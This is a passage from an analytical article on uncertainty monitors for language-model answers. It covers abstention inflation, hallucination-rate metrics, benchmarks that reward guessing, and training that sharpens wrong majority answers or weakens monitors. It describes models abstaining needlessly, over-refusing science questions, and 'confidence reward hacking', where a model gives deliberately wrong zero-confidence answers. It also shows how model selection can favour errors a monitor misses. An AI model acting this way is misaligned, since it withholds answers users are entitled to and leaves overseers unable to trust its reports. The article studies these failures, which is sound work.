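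The scores in Kotte's tests were often weak. The best general score, agreement among ten sampled answers, had an average AUROC of 0.82 on trivia but only 0.60 on multiple-choice science questions. Simple thresholds without a statistical guarantee reached low error rates only by withholding 85% to 87% of outputs. Combining several scores raised the AUROC by just 0.004 on average, and the combined scores never met a limit that no single score could meet.

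With a stricter threshold, a monitor withholds more right answers for each error it catches. It withholds the most uncertain answers first, so if the score predicts errors, each further batch contains a smaller share of them. Suppose the operator in the 50% row lowers the error limit from 10% to 5%, and a fifth of the next answers in the ranking are wrong. The monitor must then withhold about 217 more answers, of which 174 are right and 43 wrong. That is four right answers for each error, compared with one for each error among the first 350 withheld. Once fewer than 5% of the next answers are wrong, withholding them would raise the error rate among those that remain.

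Switching to a more accurate model is a more reliable way to reduce the loss. If a new model gets 120 of the 1,000 answers wrong instead of 240, and half of the withheld answers are still wrong, the monitor can meet the 10% limit by withholding 50 answers, 25 of them right. Errors may be harder to detect when they are rarer. But even if only a quarter of the withheld answers are wrong, users lose 100 right answers, compared with 175 under the old model, and receive 780 instead of 585.

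Improving the score also helps, but only down to the floor, which a better model lowers. At a limit of 30%, Kotte's 72-billion-parameter model could deliver every output in the name-extraction test. The main exception is a model whose remaining errors are mostly confident. The monitor would have fewer errors to catch but might not find enough of them to meet a strict limit.

### Abstentions that the prompt produces

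These calculations assume that a model abstains because it is unsure, but sometimes it does so because the prompt offers the option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this effect abstention inflation in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. Their study first appeared in July 2025, and its current version covers newer models.

Three commercial models answered 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed some facts and a conclusion, which the model had to judge true or false. Half of the questions were computer-generated puzzles that took between 1 and 20 steps to solve, and people wrote the other half in everyday language. Every question had a definite answer. The models then took the test again with "Unknown" as a third option.

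| Model | Puzzles, right without and with the option | Chose "Unknown" | Everyday language, right without and with the option | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4%, 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0%, 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9%, 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2%, 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5%, 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0%, 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the meaningless word almost as often. One reply included the phrase "a placeholder for uncertainty" to explain the choice of "Cerulean". On ordinary four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, adding "Unknown" changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

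However, the abstentions were related to doubt. For every 100 true-or-false questions, the "Unknown" option removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and the error rate on the questions the models still answered fell from about 21% to 9%. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on a separate set of questions where it was the correct answer. The option therefore acted like a monitor with a mediocre score and a threshold that nobody had chosen.

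Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and asked the models again about the questions on which they had abstained. The models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these questions, but guessing alone would get half of them right. A model that could reliably answer about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest would also score about 66%. By that estimate, the models abstained needlessly on roughly one in three of these questions, which is still a substantial loss.

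The models' written reasoning gives further evidence that some of these abstentions were needless. In 40.6% of the abstentions, a separate classifier judged that the reasoning had reached the correct conclusion before the model answered "Unknown". However, the classifier failed to recover the correct answer from about a third of all the reasoning texts even without the extra option. When asked why they had abstained, the models replied in at least 94.6% of cases that nobody could answer the question from the facts given.

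Repeated sampling would not expose most of these abstentions. Across three runs, the models abstained every time on 66% of the affected questions, compared with the 8% expected from independent draws. A consistency measure would count three replies of "Unknown" as agreement.

Training is a likely cause. A model learns from examples in which the right reply is to abstain, and it can then give the same reply to a question that is merely difficult. Wen and colleagues describe studies in which fine-tuning models to abstain made them refuse more questions they should have answered. Some researchers reduced the problem by also training the models to prefer answering when they knew the answer. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 family, Ling and colleagues found much less abstention inflation in the larger instruction-trained models. All three commercial models in the main test are small, cheap versions,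 so the effect is probably weaker in the strongest current systems.

Telling a model to admit ignorance can have an equally unpredictable effect. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain and tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess, to show how many correct answers it had withheld. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions without abstaining, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

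For GPT-5 mini, the instruction reduced the error rate among answered questions from 53% to 22%. But the model abstained on 710 of every 1,000 questions, and its later guesses were right on about 257 of those, so it had withheld more than half of its right answers. A perfect uncertainty score would have reached the same error rate by withholding about 38% of the answers instead of 71%. Applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence let it answer 56% of the questions and withheld only about 83 right answers per 1,000, but 32% of the answers it gave were wrong.

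Zong and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that asked for a confidence figure, listed principles of honesty and told the model it would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The reward for abstaining had the strongest effect on how selectively the models answered. Earlier experiments had found that models hardly responded to a stated penalty for errors, so they may respond better when the prompt rewards abstention. The models still didn't maximise their expected points, which would have meant answering only when they had at least a 70% chance of being right. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered.

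### How a hallucination rate can fall without an error being removed

Developers often report a hallucination rate as evidence that a model has become more reliable. One widely used version comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in law, health, software engineering and other fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) for the testing company Artificial Analysis. It originally had 6,000 questions. The October 2026 version has 3,000 and omits questions that had become too easy.

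Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports two main figures besides accuracy. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as 0. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

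Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its developer then makes it more cautious in one of two ways:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Holds back 20 right answers | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 20 |
| Holds back 25 right and 15 wrong | 35 | 5 | 60 | 8% | 30 |

The first change lowers the hallucination rate from 50% to 33% without removing any errors, because every withheld right answer adds to the denominator. The second change removes errors, but it also withholds five right answers for every three wrong ones. With abstentions scored as 0, as in the net score, the second change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

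Current models make this trade very differently. As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67, which means it was wrong on about 12% of the questions and gave a partial answer or none on about 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 57%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%.

These rates are easy to misread. The 4.2% in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) is a share of the questions that Carbon did not get right, although Voss describes it as a share of all factual questions. Voss puts Carbon among the models with at least 45% right, so it was wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions. Carbon therefore gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but also fewer right ones. Users may prefer Fable 5.2 if they can check each answer, and Carbon otherwise.

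LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the next-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. In an earlier version of the test, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0, and models of this size store relatively few facts, so they probably got these rates by declining most of the questions.

The hallucination rate also counts toward Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. The index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would get the full 5 points for the second part. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes Argon's gains on the index partly to lower hallucination. The lower rate could come from better judgment about when to answer, more caution, or both, and the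 rate alone cannot show which.

A rising rate can be equally hard to interpret. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, while its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. For every 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) did not change. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on this test than Fable 5.

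### Whose answers go missing

Withheld answers are rarely spread evenly across users, and an average can hide where they are concentrated. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives an extreme example in which a model refused questions for safety reasons, not because it was uncertain. The testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback for the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. Without the fallback, a scientist might find the model unusable even though people using it for everyday work would hardly notice the refusals.

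An uncertainty monitor can produce the same pattern when some subjects are harder than others. In Kotte's tests, a 10% limit on errors requires withholding at least 26% of answers to humanities questions and 46% of answers to science and mathematics questions. People who ask about science receive fewer answers if the operator applies the limit to each subject separately, and more errors if the operator delivers the same share of answers in both. No uncertainty score removes this conflict, because it comes from the difference in the model's accuracy between subjects.

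The best evidence here on rare topics is a test by Zong and colleagues, in which GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its right answers about mostly obscure subjects. They did not run the same comparison on well-known subjects, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss was due to rarity. People with unusual questions may have fewer other places to look for an answer.

A monitor could plausibly withhold correct answers more often from speakers of a minority dialect, although none of these results concern dialects. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, so they may be lower for correct answers written in a dialect that is rare in the training data. A consistency score could also be too low for correct answers if the model that compares meanings classifies equivalent dialect phrases as different.

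Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are in the standard language and 100 are in a dialect, and the model gets 90% right in both. If the monitor withholds 10% of the right answers in the standard language and 30% of those in the dialect, it withholds 108 of the 900 right answers. This overall false-alarm rate of 12% is only 2 points above the rate for the standard language, though dialect speakers lose right answers three times as often. The extra loss doesn't benefit them unless the monitor also catches more of the errors in their answers.

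An operator can check for this by grading a sample of withheld answers from each group. If the score overstates the uncertainty of correct dialect answers, a separate threshold for that group can restore them, provided there are enough graded answers to set one. If the model makes more mistakes in the dialect, loosening the threshold would expose dialect speakers to more errors, so they need a more accurate model instead.

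### Partial answers, questions and searches

Instead of withholding an answer entirely, a system can express doubt or give part of the answer. Wen and colleagues describe abstention as a scale from 0, where the system delivers the answer unchanged, to 1, where it refuses completely, with these partial responses in between. Some systems use a threshold to turn this scale back into a choice between answering and refusing.

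A partial answer works well when the sampled answers agree on something. If ten samples give different days in 1998 for the launch of a television service, the system can give only the year. A partial answer is less useful when the samples disagree on the detail that matters. If a model alternates between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as the target of a cancer drug, the system could safely answer that the drug targets a form of KRAS, but that would not help a doctor decide which patients should receive it. AA-Omniscience's accuracy figure gives no credit for either a partial answer or a refusal, so a developer who optimises for that figure has no reason to offer partial answers.

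Asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request works only if the system correctly identifies the request as the problem. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, the models almost always attributed their abstentions to the question, though they had enough facts to answer it. A system that relied on this explanation would have asked users for information it already had.

A search or a second model can do more, because it can produce a right answer where the first attempt failed. In the example with 240 errors, the monitor withheld 350 answers, half of them wrong, and delivered 650 answers with 65 errors. If the system retried those 350 questions with a search, got 80% of them right and delivered all the new answers, users would receive 865 right answers instead of 585. But 135 of the 1,000 answers would be wrong, and this 13.5% error rate exceeds the 10% limit. To deliver everything within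 the limit, the second attempt would have to be right on 90% of the retried questions, which are the ones the monitor rated most doubtful.

The floor therefore still applies, but to the whole system. With an error rate of 13.5%, the operator must withhold at least 3.9% of answers, compared with 15.6% before the search. Each search takes time and money, and 175 of the 350 searches in this example would be for questions the model had already answered correctly. Running those searches is still a much smaller loss than withholding 175 right answers.

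In the Vals AI test, falling back to Opus 4.8 contributed nearly 38 percentage points of the 93.18% score on the science questions. Answers withheld because of uncertainty are likely to be harder to recover. A safety policy caused Fable 5 to refuse the questions that Opus 4.8 then received, and many of them were well within another model's ability. When a leading model is uncertain about a fact, a weaker model will often be unable to supply it either, so the second attempt needs a new source of information or a stronger model.

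## What happens when the score becomes a target

The fourth premise of the case for monitoring is that an uncertainty score stays informative once people and training processes respond to it. Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who took a finished model and measured how well they could find its errors using a score. But developers continue to change their models, and they tend to keep the changes that improve whatever number they watch.

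How much training weakens an uncertainty score depends on what developers reward. Ordinary tests reward guessing, which adds errors but has little effect on the monitor's score. Some training methods directly reward certainty or agreement between sampled answers, which can lead a model to give the same wrong answer in every sample. Training a model to state its confidence accurately can work well, but a badly chosen reward encourages it to answer hard questions wrongly.

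### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. They checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench (repairing software) and GPQA (difficult science questions), and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

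"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is Chow's rule with the penalty written into the question, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. At a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, so the model should abstain. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

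The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. In a post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns show the scores after applying their penalty to the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
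| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini has higher accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the newer model scores far higher. But both scores are negative, so a model that declined every question would score higher than either.

Accuracy-only grading also discourages developers from using monitors. Kalai and colleagues published a revised version of their argument in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on a very simple consistency monitor. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system delivered the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The results on 4,326 SimpleQA questions were as follows, with the error rates worked out from the published scores:

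| Model | Right, without and with the monitor | Wrong, without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

For GPT-5, the monitor removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile for most uses, but accuracy fell for all four models, so a team that selects systems by accuracy would leave the monitor out. When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, the second answer improved the score at every penalty they tried, from 0 to 9. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining.

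The models also abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. Earlier experiments had found almost no such effect, perhaps because the models or the wording differed. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the monitor, so they were still answering far too often.

The proof identifies the best strategy for passing a test, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from tests. Models do guess without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Stating the penalty solves only part of the problem, a limitation acknowledged in the *Nature* paper, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt includes a scoring rule but still guess on ordinary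 questions.

The pressure to guess rather than abstain has a fairly mild effect on a monitor that measures agreement between repeated samples. The model abstains less often, which leaves more errors for the monitor to catch. But guesses usually differ between attempts, so disagreement is still linked to error and repeated sampling can still catch them.

### Training on certainty or agreement

That link is much less reliable when developers train on the score itself. Reinforcement learning assigns rewards to a model's outputs and makes the high-reward ones more likely. The rewards usually come from checking outputs against known answers, which are expensive to collect and scarcer for harder problems. Some developers have therefore used the model's own certainty as the reward.

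*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a dozen such methods. Their rewards are largely the same numbers that monitors use. One method uses the probability of the whole answer, several use the average entropy of its tokens, and TTRL gives 1 point to each sampled answer that matches the majority. EMPO groups the sampled answers by meaning and rewards each with its group's share of the sample, which is the p in the formula for semantic entropy.

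The mathematics of majority voting shows why this is risky. Let s be the share of samples that give the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, the new share would be

s × e^(1/β) / (s × e^(1/β) + 1 − s),

where β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 30% of the time. If e^(1/β) is 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer:

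| Rounds | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | Chance that ten samples all give the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 18% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 63% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.3% | 94% |

Before training, a consistency monitor would almost certainly detect disagreement and could flag the question. After eight rounds, the ten samples will usually have a semantic entropy of 0, and the monitor will rate the wrong answer as safe. Drawing more samples hardly helps, because the model now almost never gives the right answer. Training has made the model more confident in the wrong answer without teaching it anything new about the question.

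Real training moves only part of the way in each step. He and colleagues prove that training still converges on the initial majority answer, as long as the majority never changes and each step increases its share. They call this sharpening. It makes the model give the right answer more reliably on questions where the majority is right, and makes the errors permanent where the majority is wrong.

Experiments by He and colleagues show both effects. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once using the right answers and once using the majority vote among the model's own answers. At first, the majority-vote version matched or outperformed the other on three sets of competition problems. Then its answers kept growing more consistent with one another while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number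 of samples and β, but performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The type of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced answers that were too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with a reward for token probabilities that were far from uniform. In each case, a developer who watched only the rewarded number would have seen steady improvement, and a monitor using that number would have rated the short or repetitive answers as the safest.

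He et al. also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy. On 22 of them, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Training on few problems was safer for accuracy, since the model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. He and colleagues therefore consider agreement training safe for adapting a model to a small set of problems. But it would still undermine a consistency monitor on those problems, because agreement on the 32-problem set rose to nearly 100%.

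In an extreme version of this test, the majority answer was initially wrong on almost all of the 32 problems. After 100 training steps, it was wrong on all of them and the model's answers agreed with each other more often, yet accuracy on other competition problems improved. A developer judging the change by those other problems would have approved it. He et al. did not run a monitor on the trained model, but a monitor based on agreement would have had almost nothing to detect on the 32 problems.

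A model can also earn this kind of reward without solving anything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model that answered "0" to every mathematics problem would receive the full reward under majority voting. They propose a reward that also takes the reasoning into account. It is higher when the model already favours its final answer at most of the intermediate steps, and when the last step at which it favours a different answer comes early. With this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 68.2% on a mathematics test, up from 65.4%. But the reward still comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, and He and colleagues include it among the methods that sharpen what a model already prefers.

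### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

An obvious response is to reward variety too. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studied a bonus for rare answers, equal to minus the natural logarithm of an answer's share of the samples. If seven of eight samples give the leading answer and one gives another, the bonus is ln(8/7), or 0.13, for the leading answer and ln 8, or 2.08, for the other, a difference of 1.95. The majority vote gives the leading answer 1 point more than the other, so the bonus outweighs the vote only if the developer multiplies it by more than 1/1.95, or about 0.51.

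They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's majority answer was initially wrong on half of them. In six runs without the bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems collapsed within 200 steps, meaning a single answer made up at least 95% of the samples. These figures exclude problems on which the model was nearly unanimous from the start. With a bonus weight of 0.6, just above the predicted minimum, at most 2% collapsed.

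With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was right on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But the model's accuracy on a single attempt was only 36.5% with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. An operator who used the bonus would probably preserve the disagreement that a consistency monitor needs, but lose nearly 12 points of accuracy.

Sometimes it is better not to train on agreement. When Hwang and Hwang had a separate scoring model choose among 32 samples, the untrained model did best, with 60.3% of answers correct, compared with 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the one trained without it. Agreement training had improved the typical answer but left the scoring model fewer correct answers to choose from.

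Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration methods that treat all answers alike preserve the order of the answers' probabilities, so no amount of such exploration makes the right answer overtake a more popular wrong one. In the example with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, a bonus could stop the wrong answer from reaching 99%, but the wrong answer would still be more likely than the right one. The proof covers one question at a time, but in practice training on one question also affects others. In one of their tests, this sometimes changed which answer led. A developer cannot rely on this accidental effect to favour the right answer.

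Correcting a wrong majority requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a program that checks them. He and colleagues tried this with a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so the model judged its own attempts. Around step 200, it began to exploit weaknesses in its checking, and the reward became less accurate. The reward's accuracy then recovered, and the model ended up more accurate than one trained with low entropy as the reward. Code and formal proofs allow similar checks, but questions about birthdays or benefit rules mostly do not unless the checker has a reliable record.

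Answers can also become more alike even when nobody rewards agreement. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes this to alignment training, in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and human preferences. In one test, a common form of preference training kept 66% of the entropy per token but greatly reduced the variety of whole answers. When all the sampled answers had the same meaning, scores based on comparing them did no better than chance, while token entropy had a weak AUROC of 0.593.

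This is less reassuring than the result for Llama 2, whose scores found errors about as well after human-feedback training as before. Token probabilities can also become less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A score's performance on one version of a model is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on the next, even if the developer never trains on the score.

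### Training on stated confidence

Rewarding stated confidence is easier to justify, because the developer can grade the answers and reward the model for accurately estimating its chance of being right. A standard measure is the Brier score. If the model states confidence c, it loses (1 − c)² when its answer is right and c² when it is wrong. A model with a chance p of being right minimises its expected loss by stating c = p, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

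Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model can affect the outcome it is scored on, because it chooses the answer. Under the Brier score, if an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence earns an expected reward of −0.21. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns a reward of 0, which is better. The model need not plan this, since training makes whatever earns more reward more likely. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost 0 on all four question sets.

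The usual correction adds a point for being right. The reward is then 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one, where the factor k sets how much calibration counts. An honest model that states c = p expects

p − kp(1 − p),

while a deliberate error with zero confidence always earns 0. The choice of k determines whether an honest attempt pays:

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberate error |
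|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

With k = 2, the model earns more by giving up on every question where its chance p of answering correctly is below 50%. With k = 1, an honest attempt earns p², which is above 0 unless p is 0.

Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked in this way:

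1. Higher stated confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
2. Stating the true chance of being right gives the highest expected reward.
3. The expected reward for an honest answer rises with the chance of being right, so a better attempt always pays more.

The Brier score alone meets the first two but fails the third. Tan and colleagues also derive a two-part test that developers can apply. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The first part of the test requires f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c to be equal and negative at every confidence level. The second requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0. A reward that passes both parts is safe. For the rewards in the table, both ratios equal −2k, so they pass the first part for any positive k. At zero confidence,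 a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so they pass the second part only if k is 1 or less.

Safe rewards are closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues want in tests. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging those penalties over all confidence targets, with any positive weights that keep the average finite, gives a reward that meets all three conditions. For example, the reward with k = 1 gives each target t the weight 2(1 − t). A developer who expects users with both low and high stakes can therefore train for the whole range without choosing a single threshold.

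In the experiments, the unsafe reward caused large losses on two of the four question sets. These are the results for Qwen2.5 on questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed, and on a set of hard mathematics problems:

| Training reward | Documents: easy, medium, hard | Mathematics: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% | 53.1%, 39.4%, 41.9% |
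| k = 1 | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% | 51.1%, 38.0%, 39.8% |
| k = 2 | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |

With the k = 2 reward, the model lost about 16% of its right answers to easy document questions and 54% of those to hard ones. This fits the theory, since an honest attempt more often has a negative expected reward on hard questions. Some of the model's final responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Prompts can cause similar abstention inflation, but here the training reward makes giving up worthwhile.

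The theory does not predict when a model will find the loophole. On the other two question sets, accuracy with k = 2 stayed within a percentage point of accuracy with the safe rewards. A safe reward does not guarantee good results either. One that met all the conditions, a hybrid of the Brier score and a logarithmic rule, lowered accuracy on the easy mathematics problems to 33.1%. The study tested only small models, the largest of which was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so the size of the effect in leading systems is unknown.

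The safe rewards improved calibration. On a different set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 was overconfident after training on right answers alone, but well calibrated after training with k = 1, with almost the same accuracy. Training can therefore make stated confidence a better basis for a monitor, if the developer has graded answers and checks the reward before training.

Confidence reward hacking is hard to notice because it can improve the score. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 700 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 300, and reports these chances as its confidence. It gets 720 answers right, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.81. If it instead answers "Unknown" with zero confidence to all 300 hard questions, it gets only 630 right, but the AUROC rises to 0.91 and its confidence is still perfectly calibrated. A monitor with a threshold of 0.80 releases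 the same 700 answers in both cases, with the same 10% error rate. The loss appears only in the model's overall accuracy, or when a person who receives the withheld questions finds no draft answers to work from.

### Keeping the monitor out of training

The simplest precaution is to leave the monitor's score out of the training reward. The evidence supports this for certainty and agreement, because rewarding them raises the reward whether or not the answers are right. The evidence supports a weaker rule for stated confidence, because a reward that also depends on graded correctness can improve the score. The grades then need to be accurate, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading mistakes can affect the confidence a model learns to state. If a grader regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to give such answers with high confidence.

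Training on one score and monitoring another offers only partial protection. In He and colleagues' experiments, rewarding majority agreement also lowered the entropy of the token probabilities faster than training on correct answers did. An operator who trained on agreement and monitored token probabilities would be relying on a score that the training had already changed. A probe on the model's activations might keep more information, but the operator would have to test it, and probably refit it, after each round of training.

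Developers can also optimise a score without putting it into a reward. Kalai and colleagues observe in the *Nature* paper that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. The same can happen with a monitor. Suppose two candidate models each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong, and the monitor flags 50 good answers from each:

| | Errors flagged | Total flags | Errors delivered | Error rate among delivered |
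|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 80 | 130 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Candidate B | 30 | 80 | 70 | 7.6% |

A team that prefers fewer flags will choose candidate B, which delivers more than three times as many errors. The team has then selected the model whose errors the monitor misses, even though nobody trained either model to evade it. If this happens with every release, the monitor will appear to show steady progress while it catches a smaller share of the errors.

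Choosing among a few candidates optimizes for the score much less than thousands of training steps do, so the damage should build up more slowly. The developer can also detect it easily by grading a random sample of the answers that the monitor did not flag. In a sample of 200 from each model, candidate A would have about 5 errors and candidate B about 15. The developer can then choose between models by their graded results and use the number of flags only to plan the reviewers' workload.

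Complete separation is unrealistic for a company that both trains a model and operates its monitor, because staff will see which answers the monitor flags and try to fix them. This is useful if the answers become correct, which a developer can check by grading the model's new answers to the questions that used to trigger flags. If the flags have disappeared, a lower error rate means the model has improved, while an unchanged one means the monitor no longer detects the errors. Outsiders may also try to manipulate a score, and good results on ordinary questions are no evidence that a monitor would withstand such attempts.

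## Uncertainty over long tasks carried out by agents

Most of the monitors discussed so far score one answer at a time. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system, and chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. An agent that arranges travel might search for flights, cancel an old booking, pay for a new one and email the receipt. Scores designed for single answers work less well on tasks with many steps like this.

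In a long task, an agent's errors build on each other. If the agent misreads a date in step 2, it searches for bookings on the wrong day in step 3 and pays for one in step 6, and each later step looks sensible given the earlier ones. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this cascading failure. Memory can make it worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may save a guess without recording how unsure it was and later read it back as a fact.

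Tools also add uncertainty that the model's own probabilities may not reflect. In an example from Xia and colleagues, an employee asks an office assistant whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop purchase. The assistant's search returns rules for employees but very little about contractors. A model could still draft a fluent, confident answer from those rules, so the gap in the search results is a better warning than the model's confidence.

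Repeated sampling is risky when an agent's actions cannot be undone. An operator can safely ask a chatbot the same question ten times, but running an agent ten times could send ten emails. Sampling only the next action, without executing it, avoids this problem, but ten samples at each of 50 steps take 500 model calls. The samples are also hard to compare, because two different database queries may return the same result. Computing a score after the agent has finished takes less computation, but is too late to prevent an action such as a payment.

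### Why accurate steps do not give an accurate total

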